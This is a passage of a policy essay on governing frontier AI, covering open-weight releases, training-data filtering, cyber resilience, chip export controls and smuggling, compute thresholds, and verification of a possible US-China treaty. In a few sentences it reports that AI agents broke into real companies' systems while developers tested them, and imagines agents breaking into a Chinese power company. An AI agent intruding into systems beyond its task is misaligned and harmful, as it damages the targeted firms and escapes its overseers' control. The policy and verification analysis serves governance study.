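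But Howard's argument depends on defenders being able to act as fast as attackers. That is plausible for software, since a company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. It is much less plausible for a new virus, because nobody can immunize a population overnight. Howard also wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because models do harm only when someone uses them. The models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 did so while their developers were testing them, so the line between development and use is less clear than he assumed.

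A model that is good at finding software flaws could reasonably become public once defenders have had several months to use it, but one that could help someone design a pandemic virus probably should never be released.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers may be able to publish a safer model by never teaching it the most dangerous material. To test this, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text about dangerous biology from some models' training data. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. They did no worse on unrelated subjects, and the filtering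 added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a filtered model that can search the web may be much less safe than the same model without search. The experiment also used small models, and a much larger one might work out some of what the filter removed.

OpenAI filtered some training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. Before the release, it trained a version to perform harmful tasks to see how far an attacker could get. Even that version stayed below the level OpenAI calls "High" for biological and cyber risks. This is a good test for any developer to run before publishing a model, though OpenAI was again evaluating its own work.

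Filtering training data is less promising against hacking than against biological threats. Dangerous biology is a small part of the scientific literature, but writing reliable software requires understanding how software fails. A model that knew nothing about security flaws would write worse code and couldn't help fix flaws in other people's code.

### Living with capable attackers

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favor a range of defenses. They call resilience, roughly the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component today". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that governments could improve resilience without restricting what companies release, but have been reluctant to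 invest in it. One likely reason is that officials get little credit for an attack that did no damage.

Kapoor and colleagues' claim that resilience is neglected needs some qualification. They assert it in an announcement of a new research organization and don't prove it. The consultancy Gartner forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025, far more than anyone spends on making AI models behave well. But resilience is neglected mostly in places such as small hospitals, town water companies and volunteer-run free software projects, which can afford much less protection than banks and large technology companies.

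AI can make some of this protection much cheaper. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems searched real software in which the organizers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. A volunteer project could afford that cost, but someone still has to check each repair and get users to install it.

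There isn't much time to install fixes. The security company Mandiant found that among flaws attackers exploited in 2023, the average time between the release of a fix and the first attack was five days, down from 63 in 2018 and 2019. Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who installs it late may be in more danger than before its release.

Installing every update immediately has its own risks. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The update was meant to help the software recognize new attacks, so CrowdStrike had sent it to everyone at once. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those machines, the update might have crashed about 85,000.

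How soon to install a security fix depends on the machine. A clinic, for example, could install a fix today or wait a week while others discover any problems with it. If the fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 million outage, installing it today costs $1,000 on average. On a server that anyone can reach from the internet, a week's delay might carry a 1 in 100 chance of a $2 million break-in, which costs $20,000 on average, so the clinic should install the fix today. On an isolated machine where the chance of that break-in is 1 in 10,000, waiting costs only $200 on average, so the clinic should wait. The clinic also needs backups that an intruder can't reach and staff who can work on paper for a few days, because it will sometimes guess wrong.

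Resilience against fraud often means stopping the money, and two FBI programs do this without needing to find the thief. TechTarget reports that the FBI froze $679 million in 2025 after victims came forward quickly, and succeeded in 58% of the cases where it used its rapid procedure. The other program has warned more than 8,000 people in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam since January 2024, and the bureau estimates that it has saved them over $500 million.

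Lawmakers can also impose duties on the companies whose products hackers break into. Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and provide security updates, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Regulators can find manufacturers more easily than most hackers, and manufacturers want to keep selling in Europe. But the design rules generally won't apply to products already on the market before December 2027, so many older devices in homes and hospitals will stay vulnerable until someone replaces them.

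## Can control of chips and data centers reach those whom rules miss?

A hacker who hides behind servers in another country, or a developer who moves to one with looser rules, would still need tens of thousands of specialized chips to train a frontier model, and somebody has to make, ship and install them. Compute governance uses control of those chips and the data centers that house them to influence who can build powerful AI. The United States has applied it to China since 2022. Chinese companies still have far less compute than their American rivals, although smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips past the controls.

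### Why chips are easier to control than software

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain why governments might start with chips. Anyone can copy a program or a method at almost no cost, but a chip can be in only one place at a time. Inspectors can count chips and calculate the most computation that a given number of them could have done. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day at 40% of its top speed, which is typical for training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would therefore occupy about 29,000 H100s for a hundred days.

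Few companies make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the most advanced ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator who wanted to watch frontier training would have to deal with a few dozen companies instead of millions of programmers.

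### Six ways to use the lever

| Mechanism | How it works | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export licenses | A seller needs permission to ship advanced chips to certain buyers | In force in the United States since October 2022 |
| Registers of large chip holdings | Owners tell the government how many chips they have and where | President Biden ordered reports on the largest clusters in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
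| Reporting thresholds for training runs | A developer notifies the government when a run exceeds a set number of operations | In force in the European Union, at 10²⁵ |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | The provider finds out who is renting its chips and who owns that customer | In force for some Chinese customers, through export rules. A general American rule has been only a proposal since January 2024 |
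| Location checks | A chip answers a signed message, and the delay shows how far away it can be | Nvidia has built optional software. A 2025 Senate bill would make checks compulsory |
| Limits in the hardware | A chip stops or slows down unless it holds a valid digital license | Only a proposal for AI chips |

Export licenses have the longest record, but the first controls were badly drafted in places. They relied partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. The current rules also depend on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply a company headquartered in China, even with chips it keeps elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this requirement in May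 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

A register would help officials notice missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers. Some of the other 50,000 may have an innocent explanation. With a register, officials could have compared the numbers themselves and asked for an explanation.

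Customer checks depend on the company that carries them out. Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100, case by case. The seller must give BIS a list of planned remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep out foreign militaries and blacklisted companies. A Chinese company would therefore have to turn away its own country's army to comply with an American rule, and American officials would have trouble finding out whether it had.

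Location checks rely on the speed of signals rather than on trust. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets a signed reply ten milliseconds later, the round trip can't be longer than 2,000 kilometers. The chip must therefore be within 1,000 kilometers of the server, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is inconclusive because the network may be busy. A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected, but the owner then has to explain why a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars never replies.

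A hardware limit would go further, for example by making chips stop working when their license expires. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it sold graphics cards that halved their speed if they detected a popular kind of cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 a mining company had bypassed it on nearly all of them. A lock on AI chips could be much better designed, but it would also face attackers with a state's budget and physical access to the chip.

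### The American rule on remote access

For years Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting as an easy way around the export controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers data centers serving companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. It classifies customers by where they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin counts as Chinese.

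"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million a year. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings if a network makes them work as one.

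Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Sellers also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks diversion is more likely than usual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes exemptions for companies with American headquarters, if exporters file monthly reports, and for systems that recommend products or posts. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

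*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule makes data centers investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. This is the closest thing to a worldwide customer check that any government has adopted. But the rule regulates moving chips, not renting them, and American export law does not clearly cover rentals. The House bill on remote access mentioned earlier would settle that, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals contestable, so data center operators have grounds to challenge them.

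### Smuggling

The largest known smuggling case shows how hard it is to check where chips end up. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to a server manufacturer, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The indictment alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pretend it would use them itself. A shipping company allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including $510 million worth in about three weeks.

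The men allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. Surveillance cameras recorded one of the accused and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the dummies before a Commerce Department visit. A location check would have been harder to fake, because a dummy server can't sign a message. One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). On 8 December, the Justice Department unsealed another indictment alleging that a Chinese executive diverted Nvidia servers while working on behalf of Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

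Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One was to add up the alleged diversions, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, discount them for false or exaggerated claims, and scale them up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. The other was to multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The combined median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all China's AI compute. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undiscovered.

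Trade records also suggest large leaks. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The threat of long prison sentences hasn't stopped smugglers, because smuggling is profitable. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and a 50% markup on $2.5 billion is $1.25 billion. The markup also means the controls have some effect, because Chinese buyers get fewer chips for their money.

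### How Epoch AI measured Horinger

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate its capacity at about 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei didn't let them in, so they worked from satellite images and public records:

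1. They identified the buildings likely to hold AI chips. AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones, and the buildings in one of the site's three zones had too few cooling towers.
2. They counted and measured the cooling units on the other four finished buildings, which gave the heat that the units could remove and therefore the power that the computers could use, 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs that the buildings were running. Moving fans leave colored ghosts in satellite images, and one cooling tower appeared to be giving off water vapor. Three buildings seemed to be in use.
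4. They used Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to work out which chips were inside. The result was about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.
5. They converted these to H100-equivalents. A 910C does about 76% as much as an H100, so the site has about 81,000.

The 90% range for Horinger's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is accurate. Two other Chinese sites may be as large or slightly larger, so Horinger is a fair example of China's biggest data centers but not a measure of the country's total compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

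The estimate is good news for compute governance because it means outsiders can find a very large data center and roughly measure it without the owner's permission. But cooling towers look the same whether the chips are training a dangerous model or recommending products, so an inspector needs the owner's records or some access to the machines to find out what the chips are doing. The 760 H100s that matter under the November rule would also be easy to miss from space, since they could fit in part of an ordinary building.

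### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a reporting threshold set in training operations gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, a developer needs only an eighth as much after three years. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take 1.25 × 10²⁵, and its developer would no longer have to report it under a threshold of 10²⁶.

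Progress has probably been faster than that. The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who in 2024 compared language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach the same performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

| Compute needed halves every | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
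| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,900 |
| 12 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²³ | 200 |

At the eight-month rate, the threshold would miss any model trained on between 4.4 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, although today's rules would have treated one that capable as a frontier model. A Chinese company could train such a model in less than six months by renting just under 760 H100s, the limit in the November rule.

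Small developers may not benefit this much. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the improvements save a lot of compute only in very large training runs. But Ho and colleagues measured only the first stage of training, and developers have since found ways to improve models considerably in later stages.

Legislators can lower a threshold as it becomes outdated, and the AI Act lets the European Commission adjust the Act's threshold. But a lower threshold covers more people. To keep pace for three years by halving every eight months, the American limit on rentals would have to fall from 760 H100s to about 34, which cost less than $600,000 a year to rent. Many universities and medium-sized companies spend that much.

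In a 2023 paper, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave a reason not to keep lowering the threshold to cover old capabilities. The richest developers benefit from the same efficiency improvements as smaller ones, so they will usually be the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability. A high threshold still covers them, and the public then has some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. As with open-weight models, though, a delay helps much less against engineered viruses than against software flaws.

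### Surveillance and concentrated power

Governments could abuse nearly all of these mechanisms. A register shows officials who has the means to build AI, and customer checks show them who is renting computing power. Jeremy Howard's warning that restrictions on models would concentrate power applies at least as strongly to restrictions on chips.

At current thresholds, customer checks affect few people, because hardly any private individual rents $13 million worth of chips a year. Lowering the threshold would affect more people. Location checks are also fairly unintrusive, since they reveal roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing.

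Remote shutdown is more worrying because anyone who held or stole the keys could switch off a hospital's computers as well as a reckless developer's. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip the company sold there. Nvidia denied there were any and argued publicly against building kill switches into chips. The security argument is sound, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest in making it. A government that only wants to catch smugglers can get most of what it needs from location checks, without the power to shut chips down.

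### Harm from small models

Much of the harm described in earlier sections took very little compute. Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic that a pocket calculator could do, and software that rejects job applicants unfairly can run on a laptop. Some specialized scientific models are also small. For this reason, President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

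Supporters mostly accept this. They want compute thresholds to pick out the few developers whose models deserve a closer look, and they leave hiring software to discrimination law. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker makes the more damaging criticism that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. A developer can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, and the extra compute this uses doesn't appear in the training total. So even a first filter needs tests of what the model can do as well as a count of training operations.

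### Do the controls build up China's own industry?

A company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has a good reason to buy Huawei's. In September 2023, less than a year after the first American controls on advanced chips, Huawei released a phone whose Chinese-made processor was more advanced than the rules were meant to allow.

So far Huawei has not come close to replacing Nvidia. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will make about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

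These forecasts assume that the United States and its allies keep restricting China's access to memory and chipmaking machines. They also stop around 2030, when Huawei plans to introduce a new design that stacks circuits vertically. If China eventually makes enough good chips, the controls will have delayed it by perhaps a decade, and the United States will have lost its influence over how Chinese developers use chips. Whether the delay is worth that loss depends on how the decade is used.

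### For whose benefit?

American officials present chip controls as a way to advance American interests, not to make AI serve humanity. The assistant attorney general who announced the smuggling charges said his division enforces export law "to protect that advantage", meaning America's. When BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule, it promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology". China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

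The government has also traded security for revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, a payment that would not reduce any danger the chips pose. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028.

Defenders can reply that a policy may reduce danger whatever its motive. Fewer chips in China means fewer developers near the frontier, and perhaps less pressure on American companies to cut precautions. But the race model discussed earlier only partly supports this, because a leader with a large advantage can be careful but doesn't have to be. The export rules don't require American companies to test their models, submit to audits or give anyone a right of appeal. A government could make these things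 conditions of owning a large cluster, as it already makes customer checks a condition of some exports. That would make chip control a human-centered policy, and the conditions would have to apply to American companies too.

### Which actors does it reach?

Large technology companies are the easiest to reach, because training a frontier model requires a data center that is visible from space. Export licenses already constrain Chinese developers. The U.S. government has the means to constrain American developers but currently asks very little of them.

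Controls on chips and data centers reach scientists mainly through their employers. A university researcher with 50 chips is far below any current threshold, and a theorist can publish a new training method without using any chips.

Control of chips and data centers mostly misses hackers, who rent small amounts of compute, steal other people's access or run open-weight models on ordinary machines. Customer checks might catch a few who rent in bulk. Chip control can still help indirectly by limiting how many developers can build the models that hackers would later steal or download.

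Governments both impose chip controls and are subject to them. The United States can slow China's military AI by withholding chips, although smuggling and Huawei's production limit the effect. Smaller states that buy all their chips abroad are more exposed. But Washington doesn't need an export license to supply the Pentagon, and no foreign government can inspect the Pentagon's data centers without Washington's consent.

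## Could rival states agree and check each other?

Neither the United States nor China can inspect the other's data centers without the other's consent, which states usually give in a treaty. Some leading AI companies want limits that also cover their rivals. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but so far only about exchanging views and reporting incidents.

### What the companies are offering

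In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes slowing AI development. He calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace. The United States would coordinate with China on safety but keep its export controls. He also wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

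OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, 30 November. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had gone further in September, when he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and promised to do so again.

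As the Future of Life Institute noted, the big developers would stop only if their main rivals verifiably did too. A diplomat who tried to turn these offers into a treaty would have to settle several things first:

- **What stops.** A slowdown could cover training, research, release or a company's internal use of its own models.
- **Who has to join.** A deal among American companies would leave out China's, and Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.
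- **How to measure capability.** No agreed test shows how much smarter than people a model is, or when a new one is "significantly" more capable than the last.
- **When it ends.** OpenAI's limits would loosen as confidence in safety grows, but a developer usually becomes confident before its critics do.
- **What happens to a cheat.** A company that discovers a rival's secret training run may already be months behind.

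### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own, postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

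The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks the delay will make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports what its model predicts for three measures:

| Measure | Median delay |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
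| The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The first estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, as the company says it will. The last assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland considers generous. All the medians come from wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the estimates slightly understate the effect of the six weeks.

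Continued research matters so much because it shortens later training runs. As a rough calculation, if better methods halve the compute a model needs every eight months, six weeks of research cuts it by about 11%. A 100-day training run would then take 89 days, and Anthropic would recover 11 of its 42 lost days on the first run alone. The forecasters estimate a far smaller delay than the remaining 31 days, presumably because they model the whole course of research, in which one late training run makes little difference.

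Amodei and Lifland may both be right, since a six-week delay could take away a good part of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing the date for everyone else. A company that slowed down alone would give up too much for too little benefit. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

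### What would inspectors check?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were computing. In a 2025 study for RAND, Mauricio Baker and colleagues found that states could eventually check this in six largely independent ways. Some rely on security features in the chips, some on separate devices attached to them, and some on people, such as whistleblowers. The methods are at very different stages:

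| Method | What it could reveal | Is it ready? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | How many chips each side admits to having, and where | Yes, but someone has to check them |
| Satellite images and other intelligence | Large data centers that a state left out | Yes, for large sites |
| Inspections | Whether a site holds the chips on the list | Yes, if the host opens the door |
| Power and network sensors | Whether thousands of chips are working together, as large training runs require | Partly. The sensors exist, but they have yet to prove themselves against a state trying to fool them |
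| Re-running samples of the work | Whether the chips computed what their owner declared | No. Researchers have worked out the method but not a system that rivals would trust |
| Reports from the chips themselves | The same, without a visit | No. They need secure hardware that a state can't alter |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Yes, but results depend on how safe it is to talk |

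Past smuggling would make China's first declaration hard to check. If Epoch AI is right that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents, China could declare 95% of them and still hide the 29,000 it would need for a secret run of 10²⁶ operations. Those 29,000 chips would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as a town of 30,000 homes, and intelligence agencies could look for that power use.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023 that works roughly like this:

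1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. It can't change a copy later without changing the fingerprint.
2. Inspectors pick some intervals between copies at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the recorded training and checks that it arrives at the next.
4. Inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

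If a developer has faked 5% of its records to hide a secret run, inspectors who re-run 60 random samples have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If only 0.1% are fake, they need about 3,000 samples for the same chance. But in a data center with 100,000 chips, 0.1% is just 100 chips, which inspectors could tolerate missing.

The difficulty is the computer that both sides must trust. It would handle some of the most valuable secrets in either country, so each side would worry that the other had built in a way to steal them. Repeating a training run also rarely gives exactly the same result, because chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors would have to decide how large a mismatch is suspicious.

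Some promises are much easier to check than others. In a 2025 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. If a treaty required half of all chips to be switched off, inspectors could enforce it now with padlocks, cameras and a list of serial numbers. If it allowed the chips to serve customers but not train new models, inspectors would need most of the unfinished tools. Amodei's waiting period would be harder still to check, because a new model that writes code for a customer does much the same work as one that writes code for its own successor.

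People inside the companies could help with this, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. Neither government is likely to give a rival's citizens that much access. An engineer in either country who told foreign inspectors about a secret project would risk prison for revealing state secrets, unless the treaty made such reports legal and both governments honored it.

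### Nuclear inspections, germ weapons and the ozone layer

People who favor an AI treaty often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras to detect if eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, go missing. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although alliances and American pressure also helped limit the spread.

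The nuclear inspection system has failed against determined states. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, which led the International Atomic Energy Agency to seek wider access from 1997. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Plutonium is also easier to police than AI, because it gives off radiation and can't be copied, whereas a finished model can be carried out of a data center on a few hard drives. And the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly constrains countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI treaty would have to constrain the two leading countries. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better model for this. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of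 the other's missile plants for 13 years. Those governments trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now. But they were counting missiles, which, unlike AI, have no civilian use. The treaty also collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaking from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying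 it would expose American secrets without catching cheats.

Negotiators could hear the same objection to an AI treaty, but a frontier data center is easier to find than a germ weapons laboratory, because it is visible from space, while the laboratory can fit inside an ordinary vaccine plant. Negotiators would also be asking governments to give up something they value more. President Nixon had already given up America's biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers thought they had little military use, and no major government thinks that about AI.

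The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did best of the three. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its members agreed not to trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. A fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Every UN member state eventually joined, and the world has stopped making about 99% of the chemicals. Scott Barrett has argued that the trade ban worked because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

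States could copy this by refusing to sell advanced chips to any country that rejected inspections. That would put great pressure on a small country that imports all its chips. It would put less on China, because the United States already withholds many of its best chips, and none on the United States, whose companies design them. The ozone treaty had other advantages too. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, but a company that gives up a more capable model has nothing as good to sell instead. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air, which would not reveal a training run. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of a banned chemical, which researchers later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

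### Where the talks stand

The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over frontier AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel reports on evidence but can't prescribe policy or cover military uses. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

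The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and in September it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman asked at the meeting for common standards on testing and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. But the United States and China can each veto any Council action to enforce those standards.

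The two countries' own talks have moved faster. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. But the two governments use different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a Chinese statement about "AI".

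The channel could be useful even without inspections. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as agents have done to other firms, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether it was an attack. They could use the channel to ask, though they couldn't check the answer.

Trump has shown little interest in going further. A week after the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Those controls are a problem for any treaty because China is unlikely to let inspectors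 count its chips while the United States uses such information to find and punish the people who supplied them.

Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to bring both countries into a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which people could intervene in AI systems, developers would report incidents, and independent bodies would check safety, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A country could do all of this at home without letting in foreign inspectors, so the compact is easier to sign but does little to reassure a rival.

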